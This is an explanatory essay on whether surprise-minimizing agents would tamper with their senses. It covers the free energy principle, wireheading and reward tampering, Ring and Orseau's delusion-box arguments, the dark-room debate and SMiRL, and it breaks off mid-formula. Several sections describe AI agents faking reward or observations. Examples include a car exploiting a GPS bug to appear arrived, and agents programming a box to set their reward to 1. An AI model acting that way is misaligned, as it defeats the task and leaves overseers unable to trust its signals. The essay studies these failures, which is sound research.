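# Whether surprise-minimizing agents would tamper with their own sensory evidence

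## Surprise, evidence and what counts as tampering

A surprise-minimizing agent adjusts its beliefs and chooses its actions so that what it senses matches what its model of the world predicts. The idea comes mostly from the free energy principle, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s to explain perception, action and learning with the same mathematics. The theory starts from the fact that a living thing survives only within a narrow range of conditions, so the sensations typical of those conditions should be common and other sensations rare. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, give the example of a fish, which is nearly always in water and breaks down if it stays out for long. On Friston's account, organisms persist by keeping sensations that are untypical for them rare.

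Put that way, the agent's aim is to have the right sensations. It could get them by improving its situation, or by interfering with its senses or instruments until they register a good situation that does not exist. The question of whether a surprise-minimizing agent would ever prefer to interfere applies to brains as much as to artificial agents. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents with a numerical reward, call a closely related problem wireheading. An agent that wireheads raises its reward signal by interfering with how the signal is produced or measured, instead of doing the task.

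### A cold room

A person in a cold room expects the thermometer on the wall to read "warm", but it reads "cold". They can revise their expectation and accept that the room is cold, light a fire, stop looking at the thermometer, or hold its bulb in their hand until it reads "warm" without warming the room.

| What the person does | Room | Reading | Does the reading still depend on the room? |
|---|---|---|---|
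| Revises the expectation | cold | "cold" | yes |
| Lights a fire | warm | "warm" | yes |
| Stops looking | cold | "cold", but unseen | yes |
| Warms the bulb | cold | "warm" | barely |

Lighting a fire and warming the thermometer with a hand can produce the same reading, so a score that depends only on the reading cannot distinguish between them. Using the hand also takes less work.

### Surprise and free energy

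In this literature, the surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), the negative natural logarithm of the probability p(o) that a model gives it. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61, and one that the model treats as certain has a surprise of 0. Buckley and colleagues prefer the word "surprisal" because "surprise" has led many readers to think of the feeling. Someone who sits in the cold for an hour may feel only bored, but each reading of "cold" will still have high surprise under a model in which warmth is likely.

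The probabilities come from a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce observations. In the cold room, the hidden cause s is the temperature and the observation o is the thermometer reading. The model combines a prior p(s), which is how likely each temperature is before anyone looks, with a likelihood p(o|s), which is how likely each reading is at each temperature. Their product is the joint probability p(o, s). Summing it over every possible cause gives p(o), which determines the surprise. This is easy for one thermometer but usually infeasible for everything that might cause a pattern of light on a retina, because the number of calculations can grow exponentially with the number of states. Friston proposes that organisms use a substitute they can compute.

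That substitute is free energy, F. It needs only the generative model and the agent's current belief about the causes, written q(s). An agent can compute it as the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s). Rearranging the same quantity splits it into two parts:

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)]

The term −ln p(o) is the surprise. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the two distributions are the agent's belief and the exact posterior p(s|o), the belief that Bayes' rule would yield from that model and that reading. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise, and the two are equal when the agent's inference is exact.

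Suppose the model gave the reading "cold" a probability of 0.01, and Bayes' rule now puts the chance that the room is warm at 10%, but the person is slow to update and still puts it at 90%. The gap is then 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76, and free energy is about 6.4. As the person's estimate falls to 10%, the gap closes and free energy drops to 4.61. The remaining 4.61 is the surprise of the reading itself, which perception can't reduce because that would take a different observation.

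That holds for a fixed model. *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) distinguishes perception, which adjusts the agent's internal model in the short term, from learning, which does so in the long term. Learning can change the probabilities. After a winter in that room the person may expect "cold", and the reading then has low surprise although nothing on the wall has changed. Lowering surprise this way involves no tampering, but it can be fatal. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, imagine someone with a body temperature of 39.8°C who adapts until they expect that temperature, and who would not live long. Bruineberg and colleagues therefore measure surprise against the conditions that the body needs, which do not change with expectations, and conclude that only action can reduce it. The agent's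 own model can differ from this standard, and the agent has direct access only to its model.

### Acting on expectations

Active inference is the theory that agents act to make their observations match what their model predicts or prefers. It treats goals as expectations. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes this as an optimism bias, in which the model gives preferred sensations a higher probability, which makes plans that lead to them more plausible. The agent chooses among plans using expected free energy, a score that combines preferred outcomes with expected information gain.

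Buckley and colleagues built about the simplest agent that works this way. It sits on a line near a heat source, senses the local temperature and how fast that temperature is changing, and can act only by moving. It starts where the temperature is 20, with a model in which temperature settles at 4. While it is held still, with equal confidence in its senses and its model, it forms a belief between the 20 it senses and the 4 it expects, and free energy falls as far as it can through inference alone. When it is allowed to move, it travels until the sensed temperature is 4, and free energy falls again.

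The agent adjusts its velocity to lower free energy, which its actions affect only through its sensory signal. It works out which way to adjust from how that signal responds to its actions. It ends up somewhere cooler because moving is the only thing in this simulation that changes the signal. If the agent also had a knob on its sensor and a correct model of what the knob does, the same rule would make it turn the knob. Buckley and colleagues did not run that version, and agents that plan ahead take more into account than this one does. Still, minimizing surprise does not by itself rule out tampering.

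### Self-evidencing and the boundary of the agent

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls the circularity in such an agent's reasoning "self-evidencing". In *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), he took the term from Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, who in 1965 applied it to explanations whose only available evidence includes the event they explain. In Hohwy's example, a burglar is the best explanation for a footprint in the snow outside a window, and the footprint is also the evidence for the burglar. This reasoning is circular, but in an ordinary and acceptable way.

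Hohwy argues that brains work in the same way. A model gains support from the sensory input it explains, and an agent can also look for such input, as when someone who suspects a burglar walks to the window to check for prints. Statisticians call p(o) the evidence for a model, so lowering surprise is the same as raising the model's evidence. Hohwy's book *The self-evidencing agent* (2026) extends the idea to the existence of agents as such, and describes agents as being in "profound epistemic solitude" behind their sense organs.

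The circle becomes vicious when someone doubts the evidence. If a neighbour suggests that hoaxers made the footprint, citing the burglar doesn't answer them, because the belief in a burglar rests on the footprint. Only independent evidence would answer them, and an agent has no evidence independent of all its sensory input. Hohwy has outside deceivers in mind, whereas the person with a hand around the thermometer is the hoaxer. Whether they can deceive themselves depends partly on whether they remember what they did.

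Friston's formal counterpart to this boundary is the Markov blanket, a set of states that separates an agent's internal states from the external states of the world. Given the state of the blanket, internal and external states are statistically independent. The blanket's sensory states carry the world's influence on the agent, and its active states carry the agent's influence on the world. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes a loop from external to sensory to internal to active states and back to external states.

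Researchers disagree about how literally to take the blanket. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) distinguish a statistical tool from a claim about real boundaries in nature, and argue that the literature conflates the two. Researchers are still testing the blanket condition on particular simulated systems, as in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026). The weaker, statistical reading is enough for the cold room. The thermometer hangs on the wall, outside the person's blanket, so with both the fire and the hand, active states change something external and the person then sees the change. The blanket therefore gives no basis for counting one as tampering and the other as legitimate.

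### Drawing the line

Evidence tampering means changing a signal so that it no longer depends on what it normally tracks, without changing the thing itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a similar formal definition. It represents an observation as O(S; Θ), where S is the task-relevant features of the world and Θ describes how those features turn into an observation. An agent tampers if it pushes Θ outside its intended range. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

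A rough test for tampering is to change the quantity a sensor tracks and see whether the reading changes too. If a fire is warming the room, opening a window lowers the thermometer's reading, but if a hand is warming the bulb, the reading hardly changes. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an extreme case, in which an agent has altered its sensor to report 1 whatever the true value. The delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it, makes any such alteration possible.

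The definition only works once someone has specified what the signal is supposed to track. A thermometer in a warm hand still measures the temperature of its own bulb, and a camera with a picture held in front of it still records whatever is in front of it, but their signals no longer track the features that mattered. For a machine, the designer's intentions determine which feature matters. Nobody designed an animal's senses, so the best available standard is probably what the signal has varied with over the animal's life and ancestry. That leaves some borderline cases vague, but the hand on the thermometer bulb is a clear case of tampering.

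Ordinary action changes the thing being tracked, and the signal changes as a result. Some cases are mixed. A fire directly beneath a thermometer makes it read "warm" long before the room is warm, but the error shrinks as the room heats up.

Choosing what to look at is also different from tampering. Turning one's head changes how the scene maps to the image, but *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats that kind of change as permissible. Someone who stops looking at a thermometer may be avoiding bad news, but the thermometer still works, and the next person to look at it will learn that the room is cold. Even shutting one's eyes is permissible, because the darkness is not evidence about the room.

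A thermometer hanging in a patch of sunlight and a person misreading the scale are both examples of honest error. The evidence misleads, but nobody acted to make it mislead. A careless person might also hang the thermometer above a radiator, so that it no longer reflects the temperature of the room. This does not bear on whether surprise-minimizing agents would tamper, because the person did not choose the spot for its effect on the reading.

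Sunglasses are harder to classify. Someone who puts on dark glasses in glare makes their visual input less surprising without changing the sunlight, which seems a lot like warming the bulb. But the light that reaches their eyes still rises and falls with the brightness of the day, and they can allow for the lenses. If the relevant quantity is the amount of light striking the retina, the glasses reduce that quantity directly, and wearing them is ordinary action, like stepping into the shade.

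*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) offers a sharper test, designed for an AI assistant that can obstruct what a human sees. An action interferes with observation if some other action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward while giving a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if a person could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state, for example by blurring it, but not the reverse. Wearing dark glasses at dusk can count as interference, because they hide detail in the shadows and bring no benefit. Wearing them on a snowfield at noon does not, because they protect the eyes and may restore detail lost to glare. Neither case is tampering as defined above, because the signal still depends on the scene. Replacing the lenses with small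 screens that show a mild grey afternoon would be tampering, because the signal would no longer depend on the scene.

Emmons and colleagues also prove that interference need not produce false beliefs. A human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs about the world, though with more uncertainty. The same should be true of a single agent that keeps track of its own actions. The person holding the bulb sees "warm" but still believes the room is cold. Whether they have a reason to keep holding it depends on whether they wanted a warm reading or a warm room.

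## The delusion box and four ideal agents

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave a delusion box to each of four idealized agents with different, precisely specified aims, and worked out which would use it. They argue that agents built to collect reward, reach a goal or predict their inputs would all use the box, and that an agent built to gain knowledge would not keep using it. The prediction-seeking agent is the closest of the four to a surprise minimizer.

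### The agent and the box

All four agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, the agent sends an action a and the environment returns an observation o. The history h is the record of all actions and observations so far. The agent doesn't initially know what kind of environment it is in, so its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the observations in h, given the actions in h. It gives each program q a prior weight ρ(q), which in AIXI is 2^(−n) for a program n bits long. The weight of a history, ρ(h), is the total weight of the programs consistent with it.

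A utility function u scores each history, and a horizon function w sets how much each future step counts. The agent takes the action with the highest value v, where

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + max_a v(ha)

The value of an action is an average over the observations that might follow it, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. The value of a history is its own weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. Each value depends on the other, so the agent in effect searches every possible future up to its horizon. No computer could do this, but Ring and Orseau accept that because only an incomputable agent is sure to find the best strategy, and knowing what it would do helps work out the limits of computable agents.

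The delusion box sits between this agent and the world. Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and the box, which is a function d. The inner environment produces an observation o_inner, and the agent receives

o = d(a, o_inner)

Every action combines an ordinary move in the inner environment with a program for the box to run on that step. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can then program it to change them in any way, from altering one number to replacing the whole observation with a fixed picture. Programming the box carries no penalty. Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in that environment can react to what the agent has done to its observations.

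The agents differ only in u and w:

| Agent | Utility | Steps that count | Program for the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in the latest observation | the next m, equally | reward set to 1, the rest unchanged |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | all, with half the weight for each step of delay | the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction, otherwise 0 | the next m, equally | any sequence it can predict |
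| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | only the one m steps ahead | none for long |

### Reward and goals

Statement 1 in the paper is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Let P(DB) be the probability that the agent gives to there being a box, and r the average reward it expects without using one. If it uses the box, it gets 1 per step when the box exists and at worst 0 when it doesn't, so using the box is worth at least P(DB). If it abstains, it gets r when the box exists and at best 1 when it doesn't, so abstaining is worth at most P(DB) · r + 1 − P(DB). The agent is sure to use the box once the least it can expect from using it exceeds the most it can expect from abstaining:

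P(DB) > P(DB) · r + 1 − P(DB)

P(DB) · (2 − r) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r)

For an agent that averages 0.5 without the box, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. For one that averages 0.9, it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that is already doing well has less to gain from the box, so it has to be surer that the box is there.

These thresholds are upper limits, and the agent may well switch earlier. They rest on the assumptions that the agent gets no reward if it reaches for a missing box and a perfect score if it abstains in a world without one. Both assumptions favour honesty. If reaching for a missing box did nothing, the agent would earn the same either way in a world without one, and any probability above zero that the box exists would make it try (as long as r is below 1).

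Statement 2 extends the result to the goal-seeking agent. Let n be the number of steps in the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal, and l the number of steps needed to achieve the goal in the inner environment. Each step of delay halves the value, so using the box is worth at least P(DB) · 2^−n and achieving the goal in the inner environment is worth at most 2^−l. The agent will therefore use the box once P(DB) > 2^(n−l), if not sooner. If the box can show the goal in 3 steps and achieving it takes 10, the threshold is 1/128, or about 0.8%. If both take the same number of steps, the threshold is 1, which a probability cannot exceed, so the argument does not show that the agent would use the box.

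Both results depend on utility being a function of observations. An agent with a goal about the room itself would have no use for a picture of a warm room. For this reason, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed defining utility on the agent's learned model of the world.

### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it receives the observation it considered most probable. This is a coarser measure than surprise. The agent scores 1 whether it had given that observation a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, although the surprise is 0.67 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. But both measures favour inputs that the agent's model predicts well, and both depend only on the agent's model and its inputs.

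Statement 3 is that this agent will use the box too. The argument starts by counting mistakes. Before each observation, the agent predicts the one backed by the programs with the most total weight. If a different observation arrives, the programs that predicted it had no more weight than those behind the agent's choice, so they had at most half of the total. Every mistake therefore eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program, q, is never eliminated, so the remaining weight never falls below its weight, ρ(q). If the weights add up to 1 at the start, the agent can make at most −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes in its lifetime. Under AIXI's weighting, that is at most 1,000 mistakes in a world that takes a 1,000-bit program to describe.

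Ring and Orseau then apply the count to all the possible worlds that contain a delusion box, which together have more weight than the one world the agent is actually in. So, they argue, the agent needs fewer mistakes to learn that it has a box than to learn everything else about its surroundings. If worlds with a box had an eighth of the total weight, the counts would be 3 for the box and 1,000 for the rest. Once more than half of the surviving weight is on worlds with a box, the agent programs the box to output a predictable sequence. This replaces the observations from the inner environment, which could still have caused mistakes.

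The agent wrote the program, so it knows what sequence is coming, and a row of zeros works as well as any other. In the cold room, this agent would score as well with a screen that always showed "cold" as with one that always showed "warm". An active-inference agent has preferred observations, so the content of the sequence would matter to it.

The prediction-seeking agent also has to give up more information than the reward-seeking agent does. A reward is one component of an observation, so the reward-seeking agent can overwrite it and leave the rest alone. It keeps learning about the world and can even know that the reward is fake. The prediction-seeking agent's score depends on the whole observation, so anything unpredictable that gets through can lower it. Ring and Orseau say that this agent blinds itself, as does the goal-seeking agent, which generally has to replace the world's output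 with its own. They compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user who can still reason and receive information, and they think the two blinded agents are closer to actual human drug users.

"Blinding" may be slightly too strong a word, because the function d could let through the parts of the world that the agent already predicts perfectly, such as the alternation of day and night, without worsening the agent's score. But the agent would learn nothing more from those parts, and it would have no reason to let them through either.

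Statement 3 is less secure than Statement 1, mainly because a limit on mistakes doesn't guarantee learning. If two hypotheses disagree only about an action the agent never tries, they make the same predictions about everything it does try, so its mistakes can't show which one is right. An agent that never experiments with the part of its action that programs the box could predict perfectly for years without discovering that it has a box. It also has less reason to experiment than most agents, since trying anything new risks a wrong prediction.

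The agent's incentive to use the box is also limited. In the paper's framework each hypothesis is a deterministic program, so in the 1,000-bit world the box can save the agent at most 1,000 mistakes. Over a million steps, that raises its success rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Once the agent has learned its surroundings well enough to stop making mistakes, the box adds nothing. Ring and Orseau also define a version of each agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, but the prediction-seeking version still predicts from ρ. If it predicted with full knowledge too, it would never be wrong and would gain nothing from the box.

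Real randomness changes this, because an agent watching a fair coin gets half its predictions wrong however long it watches. It would always predict better by replacing the coin with a constant image. Animals and robots have noisy senses and encounter things they can't fully predict, so a pure predictor in their position would probably have a stronger and longer-lasting reason to blind itself than the agent in the paper does.

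### The knowledge-seeking agent

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), and it counts only the utility m steps ahead. It tries to make its history as improbable as possible by eliminating as many hypotheses as it can. Since −ln ρ(h) is the surprise of the whole history under the agent's own model, this agent maximizes surprise.

That reverses the argument about the box. Suppose the agent programs the box to show a fixed sequence. Every world with a box would return that sequence, so seeing it can rule out only the worlds without one. The weight of the history stays at or above the combined weight of the worlds with a box, an eighth in the example above, so the agent's utility can't rise above −0.125. Observations from the inner environment can lower the weight towards that of the single true world, 2^−1000, which would bring utility close to 0. Using the box blocks those observations,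 so the agent doesn't use it.

Statement 4 is worded cautiously. The optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", so it may still use the box occasionally, for instance to help confirm that the box exists. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explained the intuition that an agent can fake a reward but can't give itself new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put in. Orseau suspected that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial aim with this property.

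The argument for Statement 4 covers only the version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly, and by the end of their discussion they describe the learning version as avoiding constant use. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* gives some support for extending the argument to the learning version. Orseau proved there that, in deterministic worlds and for a class of horizon functions, the learning agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that the value of what it does converges to the best value available.

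### Noise that looks like knowledge

Randomness also causes trouble for the knowledge-seeking agent. Orseau acknowledged in the interview with Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, and that "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'".

A deterministic world with a 1,000-bit program can supply at most 1,000 bits of surprise over the agent's whole life, because the weight of the history never falls below 2^−1000. A screen that shows one of 256 equally likely patterns at each step supplies 8 bits per step, so it reaches that limit after 125 steps and continues to supply surprise indefinitely.

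*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) limits Statement 4 to delusion boxes whose programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. Otherwise, the agent could load a true random number generator into the box and produce as much surprise as it liked without observing the world.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced the aim of being surprised with the aim of gaining information. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, set out the value functions of both designs, and call the older one entropy-seeking and the newer one information-seeking. Looking one step ahead, with ρ(q) as the agent's current weight on hypothesis q, and q(o) as the probability that q gives to observation o, they come to

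entropy-seeking: −Σ_o ρ(o) log₂ ρ(o)

information-seeking: Σ_q ρ(q) Σ_o q(o) log₂ [q(o)/ρ(o)]

The entropy-seeking value is high whenever the agent can't predict what it will see. The information-seeking value is high only when the agent's hypotheses predict different observations, so that what it sees will change how much weight it gives each one.

Suppose an agent can watch a detuned television with eight equally likely patterns, or open a cupboard that it thinks is equally likely to be full or empty. Every hypothesis assigns the television's patterns the same probabilities, so q(o) and ρ(o) are both 1/8 for every pattern. Watching the television is worth 3 bits to the entropy-seeking agent and 0 to the information-seeking agent, while opening the cupboard is worth 1 bit to either. The entropy-seeking agent watches television, and the information-seeking agent opens the cupboard once, since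 looking again would tell it nothing new. The same reasoning should apply to a delusion box that contains a random number generator, because an agent that knows the generator is there learns nothing from its output.

Orseau and colleagues show that their agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take. It also avoids inescapable traps. Orseau had told Muehlhauser that an agent that aimed to predict all its possible futures might jump into a place where every observation is the same whatever it does, because it could predict perfectly there. An agent that values gaining information gives such a place no value, because there is nothing to learn there.

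Simulations agree with the theory. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) compared small versions of these agents in worlds with a dispenser that gave rewards at random. Once the dispenser was the only unpredictable thing left, two entropy-seeking agents stayed beside it. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more. When the agents used a less restrictive model, which left more to learn, the information-seeking agent explored considerably more than the other two.

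The exact formula matters even without a noisy television. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action returns an observation that would tell two possible worlds apart, but only 10% of the time, and otherwise the world ends. Another action returns an observation half the time, but it is the same in both worlds. With AIXI's standard weighting, the probabilities don't add up to 1, and an entropy-seeking agent scores the informative action at 0.432 and the useless one at 0.5, so it picks the useless one. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes the problem.

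Expected free energy includes information gain, so active-inference agents partly resemble the knowledge-seeking agent, the only design here that resists the delusion box. Unlike that agent, they also have preferred observations, which expected free energy takes into account.

### How much the arguments establish

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard notes that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. The argument about the reward-seeking agent is still strong, since it takes only a few lines of arithmetic given the assumptions. Hibbard also points out that it doesn't depend on AIXI's particular way of weighting hypotheses, and that it still holds if a single random program replaces the many deterministic ones. Later researchers have treated the conclusion as settled. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial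 General Intelligence* cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", and gives this as the reason nobody could make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks.

The agents do not start out knowing that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that each has already explored until P(DB) is as high as the argument needs. This comes close to assuming that the agents know about the box, because agents of this kind don't reliably explore. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias in its prior, so an agent whose prior rates an action low enough may never find out what that action does. Statements 1 to 3 are therefore best read as claims about agents that have already found a way to rewrite their inputs, not about how likely agents are to find one.

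The box also works perfectly, and using it carries no penalty. A reward-seeking agent that was certain the box worked would still leave it alone if using it reduced reward by more than 1 − r per step, where r is the agent's average reward without the box. For an agent averaging 0.9, any penalty above 0.1 would be enough. The agents in these arguments are also immortal, so they lose nothing by ignoring the world. By contrast, a person warming a thermometer with one hand tires their arm and keeps getting colder. Ring and Orseau drop the immortality assumption in Statements 5 and 6.

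The agents are also idealized in having unlimited computation. This is probably the least important idealization for the reward-seeking agent, since setting its reward to 1 takes little intelligence once it has the means. It matters more for the knowledge-seeking agents, whose good behaviour depends on tracking every hypothesis. Leike and Hutter proved that a computer program can get closer and closer to a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker, although nobody running the program could tell when it was close enough. They proved only a weaker result for exactly optimal agents, which leaves open the possibility that no ordinary computer can approach them in this way.

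Recent work has made parts of the framework more rigorous. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists. Ring and Orseau made a similar change when they gave the same agent four different aims. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the usual separation between agent and environment, using a version of AIXI that models its actions with the same rules as its observations.

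Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility and horizon functions are very specialized, whereas people will want agents that resist self-delusion while doing a variety of jobs. A knowledge-seeking agent would not tamper with the thermometer, but it would light the fire only if it expected to learn something by doing so.

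## Avoiding evidence: dark rooms and looking away

An agent without a delusion box can still make its observations predictable by going somewhere quiet and staying there. Critics of the free energy principle have long asked why animals don't do this, since an organism that only minimizes surprise should find a dark, silent room and never come out. This objection is known as the dark-room problem.

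Hiding in a dark room is another way to lower surprise without improving one's situation. Like looking away from the thermometer, it avoids evidence rather than tampering with it. It is also much easier than rigging a sensor, since almost any animal can reach a dark corner.

### The argument

Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. A surprise-minimizing agent always acts to minimize surprise.
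2. Surprise is lowest where there is nothing to sense.
3. So the agent will look for such a place and stay there.
4. Animals don't do this, and one that did would starve without reproducing.
5. So something other than minimizing surprise drives at least some of what animals do.

*The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (2019) describes the dark room as whatever state, literally dark or not, an agent would occupy if it only minimized a weighted sum of its prediction errors. These errors are the mismatches between what the agent predicts and what it senses.

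Sims argues that the dark-room problem combines three complaints. The negative problem is that a surprise minimizer apparently ought to shut out all stimulation. The positive problem is that, even if it has some reason to leave the room, it seems to have no reason to play, explore or take advantage of good luck. Sims quotes a 2012 paper by Gershman and Daw, who ask whether a wolf that suddenly finds plenty of deer should eat only its usual amount, and whether someone who has always been poor should turn down a winning lottery ticket. *Cultivating creativity* extends this worry to creative work, as the "enlightened room problem". The charge of triviality is that a theory flexible enough to solve the first two problems may explain nothing, because it may fit anything an animal could do.

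One response is to deny premise 1 and allow a second source of motivation, such as simple trial-and-error learning that repeats whatever brought reward before. Sims points out that this solves the problem but gives up the theory's main attraction, that it explains perception and action with one mechanism. In the detailed versions of this proposal, a predictive model also decides when to use trial-and-error learning, so minimizing surprise still governs behavior. Most defenders of the theory deny premise 2 instead.

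### Surprising for whom?

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Friston answers the dark-room problem by arguing that surprise exists only relative to a model. The entropy of the input, H(s), measures how much the input varies, while the average surprise, H(s|m), measures how badly a model m predicts it. A dark room minimizes H(s), but the theory is that agents minimize H(s|m).

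Suppose a person's eyes register "dark" once a minute for a day. The input never varies, so H(s) is 0. If the person's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01, the average surprise is 4.61. A cave beetle whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99 would have an average surprise of 0.01 in the same room. Friston accepts that some animals are dark-room agents, and cites troglophiles, which have evolved to live in caves.

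Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, draw the same distinction and attribute the dark-room problem to a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". They treat the reasons for exploring as a separate question. But the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated the objection in a recent book, and *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers it much as Friston did in 2012.

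The answer is more convincing once it includes sensations from inside the body. Someone sitting in the dark gets hungry and thirsty, and Sims notes that this becomes more and more surprising under a model that predicts a fed and hydrated body. So for most animals, staying in a dark room fails even to minimize surprise.

This only works if the expectation of being fed stays fixed. A person who could learn to expect hunger, as the person with a fever in the first section learned to expect a high temperature, would eventually find the room unsurprising. Other beliefs change with evidence, but Sims suggests that the body's structure and chemistry hold some innate expectations in place. Cyanobacteria, for example, have a chemical clock that switches them between photosynthesis by day and nitrogen fixation by night. Light can reset the clock, but the clock keeps a cycle of about 24 hours even without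 light. Sims treats this built-in rhythm as a prior expectation, although a bacterium has no brain.

Sims also suggests that although a lottery winner's sudden wealth is improbable given a lifetime of poverty, a more basic expectation of having food and other resources could outweigh that. This is plausible, but it also shows how easily a defender can add an expectation to fit whatever an animal turns out to do.

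Thornton makes this complaint in the 2012 conversation, using four imaginary robots that film football matches. All four minimize surprise, but they assign probabilities differently, and each has just received an image with a pink blob in one corner. The first bases its probabilities on how light falls on solid objects, so it moves around to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second uses the statistics of the image itself, finds the blob unsurprising and does nothing. The third expects texture in every patch of the image, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands that there is a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

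Friston and Clark reply that evolution, or a robot designer, would select among these models. Friston adds that only one possible model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark isn't fully satisfied, because somebody still has to specify the robots' job and the length of the averaging period. Friston also concedes that part of the theory is a deliberate tautology, like the claim that fit organisms survive: "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist."

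So a surprise minimizer need not hide, but the principle doesn't rule out hiding. The robot with the tartan flag has in effect found its dark room, because its probabilities are about patterns of pixels and the flag supplies a pattern to which it assigns high probability. It will stay in front of the flag, though selection might well remove such a robot from a population eventually.

### The 2020 exchange

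Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They wrote that an agent could "hack" the minimization of prediction error by placing itself in highly predictable surroundings. They also thought the standard replies made the theory untestable. One reply appeals to hunger, but this seemed to them to redefine what counts as surprising. Another is that leaving the room raises prediction error now but lowers it later, because the agent learns something useful. They objected that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which don't seem to lower prediction error even over a lifetime.

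Two groups responded in the same journal. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark explain how a prediction can become a goal by gaining precision, which is its estimated reliability. A prediction with high precision resists contrary evidence, so the agent acts to make it come true instead of dropping it. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth. Habits gain it through repetition, and other predictions gain it when people adopt the expectations of parents or friends. Predictions about the body don't always take priority over the others, and Van de Cruys and colleagues cite hunger strikers as an example.

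The two critics answered with a "Homeostatic Room", which keeps the body in balance. A surprise minimizer should want to stay there, but most people would leave. A defender can reply that people also predict seeing their friends and going on hikes. But then these "optimistic" predictions are just predictions of what someone wants, and the theory still relies on the desires it was supposed to replace. This is a good objection to the claim that prediction can replace desire, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a surprise minimizer would stay in the room, because an agent with those predictions would leave whether we call them predictions or desires.

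Seth, Millidge and colleagues defend the long-run reply in *Curious Inferences*. An agent that minimizes surprise over the long run has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will seek out new experiences even if they raise prediction error for a while. Expected free energy includes a term for reducing uncertainty. They say the reply is testable because the same mathematics makes specific predictions about behavior such as eye movements. They admit that it may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, and they describe the free energy principle as a framework for producing hypotheses rather than a directly testable hypothesis.

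Curiosity gives an agent a reason to leave the dark room only while it has something left to learn. If an active-inference agent had already learned everything it could about the outside world, only its preferences would give it a reason to leave. It would learn nothing more by going out, just as the information-seeking agent would have learned nothing more by opening its cupboard a second time.

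### SMiRL

This debate has lasted so long partly because it is hard to determine what an animal's model predicts. With an artificial agent, the programmer decides how the agent measures surprise and can watch what it does. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents whose only reward was for being in familiar states, a method they called surprise minimizing reinforcement learning (SMiRL).

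At each step t, the agent reaches a state s_t and receives the reward

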